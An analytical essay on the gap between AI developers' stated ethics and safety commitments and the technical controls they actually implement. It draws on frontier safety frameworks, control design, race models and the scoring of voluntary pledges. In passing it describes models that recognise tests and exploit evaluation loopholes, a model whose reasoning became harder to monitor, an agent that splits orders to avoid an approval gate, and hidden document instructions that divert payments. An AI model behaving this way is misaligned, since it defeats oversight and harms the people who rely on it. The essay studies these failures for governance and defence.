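# The gap between stated AI ethics commitments and implemented technical controls, and whether it is widening

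## What counts as a commitment, a control and a gap

Companies, governments and other organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have published many statements about how they intend to do so responsibly. Some name values, such as fairness or human oversight. Others promise a practice, such as testing a model before release or restricting who may use it. The AI systems are actually restrained by mechanisms in and around them, such as access limits, content filters, watermarks, monitoring, and gates that hold back a release until the model passes a test. Since at least 2019, critics have argued that the statements promise much more than the mechanisms deliver. The size of this gap, and whether it is growing, depends a good deal on what one counts as a commitment or a control.

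A commitment is a published statement by which an organisation binds itself to a practice, in wording that can range from "must" to "may". A technical control is a mechanism in or around an AI system that prevents, limits, detects or records a kind of behaviour or use. A filter on a chatbot's answers and a log of its actions are both technical controls, but an ethics course for staff is not.

The implementation gap is the difference between the controls an organisation has promised and those it has in place. The adequacy gap is the difference between the controls in place and those that the system's risks require, whether or not anyone promised them. A developer can break a promise to install a control that hardly mattered, or keep every promise and still leave a dangerous system badly guarded.

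### From principles to frameworks

The earliest commitments were mostly AI ethics principles, meaning general values that an organisation says it upholds without saying what it will build. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The issuers largely used the same vocabulary, with transparency appearing in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. But they could use the same word for quite different commitments. Some took transparency to mean publishing source code, others describing a system's limitations, and others disclosing investments in AI.

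In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines and found that 19 had no technical content. Twelve of the 21 dealt with human oversight, control or auditing, yet Hagendorff still asked how anyone was supposed to obtain human oversight. He also listed it among the goals where it is hard to tell whether efforts are succeeding, as one might expect when nobody has specified the goal.

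In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) described a "principle-implementation gap" and tried to list what organisations had done to carry out their principles. They found 121 implementations in 14 countries, but 61 of these were themselves guidelines, laws, standards or governance schemes, and only 28 were software. A government can issue a guideline on how to follow its principles without any AI system behaving differently. Counting such documents as implementation therefore makes the gap look much smaller than counting only technical controls.

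The commitments became more specific in 2023. That July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary pledges to the US government. The preamble, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), still rests on three broad principles: safety, security and trust. But the pledges themselves are to carry out particular activities, including security testing before deployment, sharing information about risk management, and investing in cybersecurity safeguards, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the US privacy group EPIC. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*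 (2023). A pledge to test before deployment is specific enough for an outsider to check for the test, and researchers have since scored the companies on that basis. But the phrase alone doesn't specify how rigorous the testing must be or what must happen after a bad result.

Frontier safety frameworks were supposed to fill in some of this. In these documents, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger controls. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had gained further signatories by February 2025.

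Commitments vary in how exactly they are worded. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers edit these documents, quotes what Anthropic says it will do if a model still in training proves at least as capable as a comparison model: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's scale of safeguards.) This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if adequate controls are missing. It has a trigger, an actor, an action and a condition for resuming. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Anthropic undertakes to "develop plans" to audit its security programme, a promise that a developer could keep by writing a plan without carrying out an audit.

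Frameworks still leave developers discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates twelve providers against 65 criteria drawn from risk-management standards, found that most providers attach conditional phrases to their critical commitments and leave the final decision to their own executives. So although the documents have become more precise about what a developer would do, they have become less clear about whether it is obliged to do it.

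The vocabulary has also shifted, at least at OpenAI. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles from the company's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025. Forms of "safe" rose from 64 mentions in 2022 to 687 in 2024, and "risk" rose from 45 to 386. "Ethics" peaked at seven mentions in 2024. The article that used the word most announced a new compliance officer who had held a job at Uber with "ethics" in its title.

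Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly omits ethics vocabulary. Their table supports only the weaker claim that talk of safety grew while the word "ethics" was already rare. That word never appeared more than twice in any year before 2024, so there was little to omit. The evidence also covers only one company. The growth in safety language still affects what outsiders can measure, because OpenAI's articles link "safety" to tests, checks and committees that outsiders can look for. Values without these are harder to check.

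### How a principle becomes a control

Human oversight is a useful principle to trace from commitment to technical control, because many guidelines invoke it and at least part of it can be built. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes a method for doing this with AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. The example is an agent that buys supplies for a company by searching vendors' catalogues, comparing quotes and drafting purchase orders.

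The method begins with a governance objective, a statement of what ought to be the case. For human oversight the objective might be that people stay in charge of what the agent spends. No engineer can build that as it stands, so somebody has to turn it into a specific requirement. Koch's requirement is that a human must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000. (The figure is an illustration, and no standard sets it.)

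The technical control is an approval gate, which checks the price of each order and holds any order over the limit. Because the gate can stop an order while the agent is running, it is a runtime guardrail, Koch's term for a control that allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action during execution. Many technical controls are not guardrails. For example, a login that opens only the procurement system also limits the agent, but the company sets that limit in the design, before the agent does anything.

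The last step is assurance evidence, which means records showing that the control exists, that it ran and what effect it had. For the approval gate, these records are an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter.

Koch writes every control as a list of seven items, κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. Koch fills in the list for a neighbouring rule, that only approved vendors may receive orders. For the approval rule it would look like this:

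| Item | Meaning | In the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | who acts | the procurement agent |
| x | kind of action | creating a purchase order |
| r | resource or outside effect to protect | the company's money |
| φ | condition | the price is above EUR 5,000 |
| δ | decision | hold the order and pass it to a human |
| ε | evidence | approval token, requester's identity, timestamp, log entry |
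| o | accountable owner | the procurement department |

The list is a decent test of how much a commitment requires of anyone. Anthropic's sentence about pausing specifies the actor, the action, the condition and the decision. A promise of "meaningful human oversight" specifies almost nothing on the list, so whoever supplies the details later decides what the promise meant.

Some of the objective's meaning can also be lost when it is implemented as a gate. Suppose the agent needs EUR 12,000 worth of equipment and places three orders of EUR 4,000. None of them triggers the gate, so no human sees the purchase. Koch warns more generally that an agent's steps may each look harmless and still add up to an unacceptable result. Or suppose the manager approves everything within two seconds. The log will be complete, but it will prove only that the gate ran, not that a person was in charge.

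A document and a control can therefore both exist without the principle being fulfilled, though this is not a reason to avoid building the gate. Koch makes the related point that an organisation can satisfy a management standard for AI, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization, while its agent lacks meaningful runtime controls. The method is a proposal worked through on one constructed case, and Koch leaves testing it in real deployments to future work.

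### Principles that resist a runtime rule

The approval rule suits automatic enforcement for reasons that don't apply to every principle. The price is known before the order is sent, the threshold is exact, and an order is hard to cancel once a vendor has it. Koch turns these features into a rubric, under which a control belongs at run time when software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is definite and needs little social or ethical judgment, later correction would come too late, and the result leaves a clear record.

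The same procurement agent must rank suppliers in a way that is fair, explainable and contestable, a requirement that scores poorly on the rubric. If the ranking works against small firms, the pattern may show only over hundreds of orders, and people will disagree about whether it is unfair or merely reflects price. Koch puts proportionality, human acceptability and societal impact in the same group. Each needs judgment about context, and a rule simple enough for software to apply would enforce something narrower than the principle.

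A company can still act on a promise of fairness. Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. These controls work more slowly than a guardrail and produce an audit report rather than a log entry for each decision, so a study that counts only guardrails will miss them.

This appears to conflict with Hagendorff, who counted fairness among the values that engineers can most easily express in mathematics, and who noticed that the principles guidelines mention most are those with technical fixes. Both claims can be true, because an engineer can measure one kind of fairness outside the moment of decision, by calculating whether a model's error rates differ between groups in a test set. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, found a similar pattern in a catalogue of 938 tools kept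 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. As of July 2025, the tools concentrated on transparency, fairness and robustness, while few dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. Papademas and colleagues used the catalogue's own labels, so the counts reflect what the tools are labelled as addressing, not how well they address it.

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of machine-learning operations, the work of deploying models and keeping them running. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, they call the difficulty of translating principles into technical rules the "policy-to-code gap". A principle, they observe, does not specify what developers should implement, what they should monitor, or which conditions should trigger an intervention. Different people make these decisions differently, and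 the resulting rules go out of date when the law, the data or the model changes. The policy-to-code gap is thus one cause of an implementation gap, and it can delay even a company that fully intends to meet its commitments.

Human oversight looks harder to build in this review than the approval gate suggests. Many of the 44 studies acknowledge a need for human review, but fewer give a concrete way to assign responsibility or fit a person's decision into the workflow. Nirujan and colleagues want "selective human oversight" because people cannot check everything, but they don't specify which cases should go to a person, who that person should be, or what happens when two reviewers disagree.

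The evidence step is often missing as well. Nirujan and colleagues describe an analysis of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers' runtime logs mostly recorded ordinary technical information, such as training metrics, and rarely included fairness measures or privacy parameters. The developers may well have had the control, but an auditor would have trouble showing it later.

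### Three quantities and two gaps

Let S be the controls that an organisation has stated it will have, I the controls it has implemented, and R the controls that the system's risks require. Then:

- implementation gap = S − I
- adequacy gap = R − I

In a hypothetical case, a developer's first model requires ten controls. The developer promises all ten and implements seven. Its next model is more capable and requires twenty. The developer promises all twenty and implements thirteen, then rewrites its framework to promise only fourteen. The rewrite reduces the gap between promised and implemented controls from seven to one, while the gap between required and implemented controls stays at seven.

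| Invented example | R | S | I | Implementation gap (share of S) | Adequacy gap (share of R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
| Next model | 20 | 20 | 13 | 7 (35%) | 7 (35%) |
| Next model, after the promise is cut | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 (7%) | 7 (35%) |

The developer nearly doubled the number of controls in place between the two models but still fell further behind. The implementation gap then dropped from seven to one without any change to the system, so counting only broken promises would show a large improvement.

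The arithmetic behind this is simple:

R − I = (R − S) + (S − I)

The adequacy gap consists of controls the developer never promised and controls it promised but did not implement. If the developer deletes six unfulfilled promises, six controls move from the second group to the first, and the total does not change. Such a deletion is a material change, which is any edit that alters a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Developers do revise their frameworks, so comparing the implementation gap at two dates means little unless the set of stated commitments (S) was the same at both.

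Whether the gap is widening also depends on whether one counts the missing controls or takes them as a percentage. If the developer had installed fifteen controls for the second model, five would have been missing before the rewrite, compared with three for the first model. The gap would have widened by count but narrowed as a percentage, from 30% to 25%.

The subtraction also assumes that every control in place is one that the developer promised and the risk requires. If two of the first model's seven controls were extras that nobody had promised, the developer would have kept only five of its ten promises. The true shortfall would be five, but S minus I would still be three, so a careful comparison matches controls one by one.

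Even careful matching of commitments to controls treats unlike things as equal. A safeguard against model theft and a watermark on the model's images each count as one control. Two filters count as two controls even if they fail on the same inputs. Similarly, Anthropic's pause commitment and its undertaking to develop plans for an audit would each count as one commitment. Researchers also don't always agree on what to include. When Nirujan and colleagues screened the full text of 455 papers, partly on whether each offered a working mechanism or process, the reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

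*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI controls might fail, goes further and treats the distance between capability and control as a single quantity, G, that changes over time. If both are measured on the same scale, G stops growing as long as control grows at least as fast as capability. The paper adds that this is not enough for safety, since inadequate controls can remain inadequate while the gap narrows. In the invented example, two more controls would cut the adequacy gap from seven to five, but five required controls would still be missing. The improvement would matter little if one of those five would have stopped a serious accident. Any such numerical gap needs a justified scale and an explicit criterion for adequacy, and R is therefore the hardest of the three quantities to specify for AI systems.

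I is hard for a more ordinary reason, which is that outsiders cannot see much of it. They can read the promises, but for the controls they mostly rely on what the developer publishes, including its system cards, the documents that accompany a model and report its tests and safeguards. Many studies therefore use disclosure-based scoring, which rates an organisation only on what it has made public and counts an undisclosed control as absent. This makes the gap look larger than it is when a company does more than it publishes, and can make it look smaller when a company describes a control that does not work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that published documents cannot show whether commitments translate into practice, and that a provider with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes.

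*Position* (2026), a paper on what evaluators can establish about AI systems, uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the assurance that governance demands and the verification that is feasible. Some of these gaps would close if developers gave evaluators structured access to their systems. Others would remain because the tools or access needed for verification are not in use at scale. Even when a developer has built the control it promised and the control works, outsiders may therefore be unable to confirm this.

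## The argument that more capable systems widen the gap

The simplest case for a widening gap is that AI systems improve faster than people's ability to control them. The quantity G in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The paper defines the capability-control gap as the difference between C_AI and C_control. C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems.

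By definition, G grows whenever capability grows faster than control. The paper says that only measurements could establish that this is happening, and it offers none. It also warns that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate. A developer whose safeguards are much stronger than its current model needs can remain safe for some time as the model improves.

Capability and control also have no common unit. One might measure capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and control by the share of harmful requests a filter blocks, but a percentage can't be subtracted from a number of hours. Converting both to scores doesn't help much, because whether the gap widens can depend on the scale. Suppose a capability score rises from 10 to 20 while a control score rises from 5 to 12. By subtraction, the gap has widened from 5 to 8. But control has more than doubled while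 capability has doubled, so the gap has narrowed on a scale that counts doublings.

The authors suggest expressing capability through the demands it places on particular safeguards, and then assessing the safeguards against those demands. This turns the capability-control gap into something close to the adequacy gap, where both sides count controls. They would also usually keep separate requirements for different kinds of failure, since a single total can hide one badly guarded route behind improvements elsewhere. An argument that the gap is widening therefore has to explain why particular controls would be missing, or why missing them would matter more. Four premises do this:

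1. Developers tie their commitments to capability, so each threshold that a model crosses makes more controls due.
2. Controls take longer to build, and are harder to verify, as systems improve.
3. Keeping a promise costs more as the commercial stakes and the number of close rivals rise.
4. The same shortfall does more harm when systems are more consequential.

### More thresholds, more controls due

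Most promises in a frontier safety framework apply only if a model has certain capabilities. A weak model has few of those capabilities, so few of the promises apply and few can be broken. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Suppose a framework commits a developer to 5 controls in total for a model at the lowest capability threshold, 10 at the middle one and 20 at the highest. A developer that always implements 80% of the required controls will be missing one at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and four at the highest. The missing share is 20% at every threshold, so requiring more controls for more capable models, on its own, widens the gap by count but not by percentage.

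The argument doesn't apply to commitments that require the same things before and after a system crosses a capability threshold. A bank that promises to audit its lending model for fairness must do the same audit whether the model is a simple formula or the latest neural network. Most of the older AI ethics principles work this way.

Thresholds are also supposed to make developers act, and sometimes they do. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In these cases controls arrived together with the capability, though this doesn't show that the safeguards were sufficient or included every promised control. If developers regularly had every control due at a threshold in place by the day of release, crossing thresholds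 would not widen the implementation gap.

This assumes that the developer knows when a model has crossed a threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The model would then appear to be below the threshold, and the framework would not require further controls. The developer would seem to have kept all its commitments even though the model lacked controls it needed.

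### Building the controls and checking them

Even a developer that intends to install every control needs time to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a "control lag", in which consequential changes to a system come more often than the developer can assess them and put an adequate response in place. Whether the lag grows depends on how the developer organises the work.

Suppose a developer changes its system every three months, starting today, and needs five months to respond to each change. If separate teams work on the changes in parallel, no more than two changes are ever waiting for a response. If one team handles them in order, three of the five changes made by the end of the first year are still waiting, as are five of the nine made by the end of the second. A constant delay therefore produces a growing backlog only when some resource, such as a team of specialists, can't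 keep pace.

According to the paper, lag need not widen the gap even then, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and the developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. The premise therefore supports a widening gap only if developers fall behind and deploy anyway.

The best recent evidence that controls also become harder to verify comes from OpenAI. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to get round a restriction. Monitorability is the degree to which such reading reveals what the model is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model reached the company's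 highest classification for cybersecurity capability. A means of supervising the model therefore weakened in the same release that increased its capability. OpenAI had some warning of this, because several of its researchers had co-authored a paper in 2025 that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI explains that the evidence of evasion comes largely from adversarial tests in which the company instructs the model to evade monitoring. It has found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it judges Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI ran these tests itself. If the results are right, Astra would misbehave less often than its predecessor but might be harder to catch when it did.

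It is also unclear how much of the decline is due to capability. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that runs information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, which lets a model do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. A standard might keep the decline from spreading if a design choice caused it, but would accomplish much less if more capable models are less readable whatever their design.

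One objection to the claim that controls take longer to build is that AI may build them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI systems to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). These "automated alignment researchers" proposed training methods and data, which had to improve the model's results on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

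The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement also held on a benchmark the automated researchers had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on. Starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results. The transfer to larger models is the most important result here because it suggests that developers do not need to start over with each generation.

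The study's main limitation, stated in its title, is that all ten failures were "well-characterized", meaning that public benchmarks for them already existed and the automated researchers could see whether a method was working. Researchers can't set up the same loop for a failure they don't know how to measure, and the decline in monitorability makes some failures harder to measure. AI might therefore quickly reduce the number of known problems while unknown ones remain. It would count against the whole premise if, over several generations of models, developers needed no more time to put adequate controls in place and monitors caught deliberately planted violations as reliably as before.

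### When outsiders cannot check

Verification also affects how organisations behave. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. Organisations then "decouple" them from daily work and rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspection. An AI company might set up a safety committee because its customers and regulators expect one, but keep releasing models on the same schedule.

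This is policy-practice decoupling, which for AI commitments corresponds to the implementation gap. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that another form, means-ends decoupling, had become more prevalent and more consequential. In this form, an organisation does what its policy requires but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. For example, a developer might run every test it promised, but none of those tests could detect the danger it was worried about.

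Means-ends decoupling corresponds to the part of the adequacy gap that consists of controls the developer never promised. It also includes controls that exist but do not work, a failure that simply counting controls will not reveal.

The theory does not predict that both gaps will widen. Bromley and Powell thought that demands for accountability were pushing organisations to align their practices with their policies. They expected the resulting monitoring to make organisations more complex, keep them in permanent reform and divert resources from their core goals where the link between means and ends is hard to see. An AI developer under such pressure might publish longer frameworks and keep more of its promises without making its models any safer.

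Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, took this further, arguing that closing one gap can widen the other. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for fish or timber. It is hard to observe what certified companies do, or to tell how it affects forests or fish stocks. To stop companies from cheating, those who run a standard write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But conditions vary by place and the causes of damage are complicated, so uniform rules often fit badly and leave companies little freedom to do what would work better.

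The same could happen with AI. A rule that every developer must put the same hundred questions about biological weapons to its models would be easy to enforce, but it would encourage developers to concentrate on those questions, and a model that recognised the test might hide what it could do. More developers would keep their promises, but the tests would reveal less about the danger. Wijen's argument is conceptual. Some of the studies of sustainability standards he cites found a positive effect, while others found a modest effect, none or a negative one. He also thinks better design can reduce the trade-off, for example by getting companies to adopt a standard's goals as their own.

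Companies can decouple policy from practice without intending to. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the outcome could be intentional or could emerge from the units' separate actions. A missing control at an AI company is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The variation among companies also makes it harder to argue that rising pressure will push all developers in the same direction.

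### Rivals and the price of a promise

Safety precautions require money and time, and a developer that spends a month on additional tests gives its competitors a month to catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins the race, and its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

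A team that succeeds gets 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the teams' abilities differ so much that skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins.

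Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se by winning. On the other hand, it wins one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal:

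ε × se/µ = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

Where the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Now suppose every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader sets its precautions at s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own at s − Δ or lower, for an expected value of at most s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its precautions at that level. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of 0.3, and one that is 0.1 ahead takes precautions of 0.1 and has a 90%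 chance of causing a disaster.

The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows capabilities | Everybody knows capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

Enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that races are safest when nobody knows any team's capability. This creates a difficulty for outsiders who want developers to publish their models' test results, because competitors can use the same results to judge how close the race is. But the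 finding is about information on capability, so it gives developers no reason to hide their safeguards.

The model does not tie risk to the capability of AI systems. The variable c measures a team's skill relative to its rivals. If every team's capability rose by the same amount, the same team would win by the same lead and take the same precautions. Raising µ, the importance of capability, reduces the risk in every version of the model. A leader that got far enough ahead would take full precautions however powerful its system was.

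So the model supports the premise about close rivals and, if larger stakes make losing more painful, the part about stakes too. It gives no reason to expect that better AI systems will bring rivals closer together, which would need separate evidence about the market. Because the model includes precautions but doesn't represent promises, a drop in s means the system is less protected, but it is an implementation gap only if the team had promised more.

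The model has no regulator, but a simple one is easy to add. Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty on each team, whether or not it wins, that rises steadily from 0 at full precautions (s = 1) to 0.25 at none (s = 0). If nobody knows any team's capability, and there are two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the penalty raises precautions from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%. With five teams, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 55%. The penalty has this effect without changing the teams' enmity or number, so stronger competition need not mean weaker controls if the penalty for breaking a rule is large enough.

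The law may not be able to provide such a penalty in time. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes this pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The pacing problem worsens the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, regulators can still intervene but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is difficult.

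The pacing problem is easy to overstate, because some kinds of law adapt faster than others. Legislators settle a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance, but a court can apply a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, to a vehicle that nobody had imagined when the ban was written. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that when facts change faster than the US Congress or its agencies can react, courts that interpret broad language will typically be more responsive, although lawyers find it harder to predict what a standard requires. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also stresses that lawmaking and interpretation can update the law for new circumstances, but predicts that AI technologies very different from today's will revive the pacing problem.

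Bengio and colleagues find that most risk-management initiatives are still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legally required. A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise it finds too expensive, which closes the implementation gap without adding a control.

A direct test of the premise about cost would compare one developer's behavior when it was well ahead with its behavior when a rival was close behind. If the developer spent as long on testing and held back as many unready models when the rival was close, that would be evidence against the premise.

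### The same shortfall, more harm

A gap can also become more dangerous even if no more controls are missing. Suppose a company uses an AI system to read incoming documents, without a filter for malicious instructions hidden in them. The first version only writes summaries. In one of every 1,000 documents, a hidden instruction corrupts the summary, which costs EUR 50 to correct. The company then upgrades to an agent that can also pay invoices. Hidden instructions still succeed in one of every 1,000 documents, but each success now sends EUR 20,000 to a fraudster.

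| Invented example | Missing controls | Failures per 1,000 documents | Loss per failure | Loss per 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes summaries | 1 | 1 | EUR 50 | EUR 50 |
| Also pays invoices | 1 | 1 | EUR 20,000 | EUR 20,000 |

The adequacy gap is one control in both rows, but the expected loss is 400 times larger in the second. The implementation gap would also be one control in both rows if the company had promised the filter. Someone who says the gap is widening may mean only that its consequences are growing, and a study that counts missing controls cannot test that claim.

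More capable systems may also fail less often. If the agent in the example recognised most malicious instructions by itself and was deceived by only one document in a million, the expected loss would be EUR 20 per 1,000 documents, less than with the summarising system. OpenAI similarly claims that Astra violates restrictions less readily than its predecessor, but this claim is about the model's behaviour, and the company has not shown that losses fall as a result.

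The harm also depends on what people allow a system to do. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, improving a model does not automatically give it broader permissions. The company could have limited the better model to reading documents and writing summaries, and each failure would still have cost EUR 50. Greater capability makes it more tempting to hand over the payments, but the company still decides whether to do so. One could test the premise by comparing losses from the same missing control in weaker and stronger systems as organisations actually deploy them. The premise would be wrong if expected losses stayed level or fell, either because stronger systems failed much less often or because organisations restricted them much more tightly.

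## Scoring companies' public record against their pledges

Testing any of these premises requires measuring the gap, most directly by taking a list of promises and looking for evidence that companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the pledges described earlier. It scored 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. This disclosure-based scoring used only what each company had chosen to publish by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

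### Turning eight pledges into 30 questions

The companies signed up to eight commitments, none of which specifies what counts as keeping it. Wang and colleagues therefore split each commitment into two to seven indicators, 30 in total, and wrote a criterion for each indicator. A company scores 1 if its public documents show that it meets the criterion and 0 if they don't, which makes 480 decisions across the 16 companies.

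Two of the researchers independently scored all 480, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. About half of the final scores were passes, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Roughly corrected for this, the agreement is about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

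The commitment on model-weight security is a good one to follow through the rubric, because it concerns technical controls. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The companies pledged to protect weights that they had not released. Wang and colleagues derived three indicators from this pledge:

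| Indicator | What a company had to show | OpenAI | Anthropic | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Security controls around the weights themselves, not just good cloud security | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Insider threats | A programme to detect insider threats that covers its models or AI services | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limited access | Only staff whose job requires it can reach the weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
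| Score | | 67% | 67% | 0% |

OpenAI had described secure research environments and a service called AccessManager, which controls who inside the company can reach sensitive resources, including weights, but the researchers found nothing about an OpenAI programme against insider threats. Anthropic had mentioned such a programme in its frontier safety framework. It had also discussed access-management tools there but had not specified that they restrict access to the weights, so it failed the last indicator. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers but had not indicated that it uses such a programme for its own AI systems, so it also got a zero on the insider-threat indicator.

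### What the companies scored

The average company scored 53% in the published paper's results, though the abstract on the journal's website gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Companies that signed early scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, separated the companies even more clearly. Its six members averaged 74% and took the top six places, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

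These are nearly the same comparison, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average. One company is too little evidence to separate the two explanations, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices fit the pledges better. Forum members also earned two of the rubric's 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, which accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

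The scores vary even more between indicators than between companies. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations for severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger the pledge listed, including a model's ability to copy itself.

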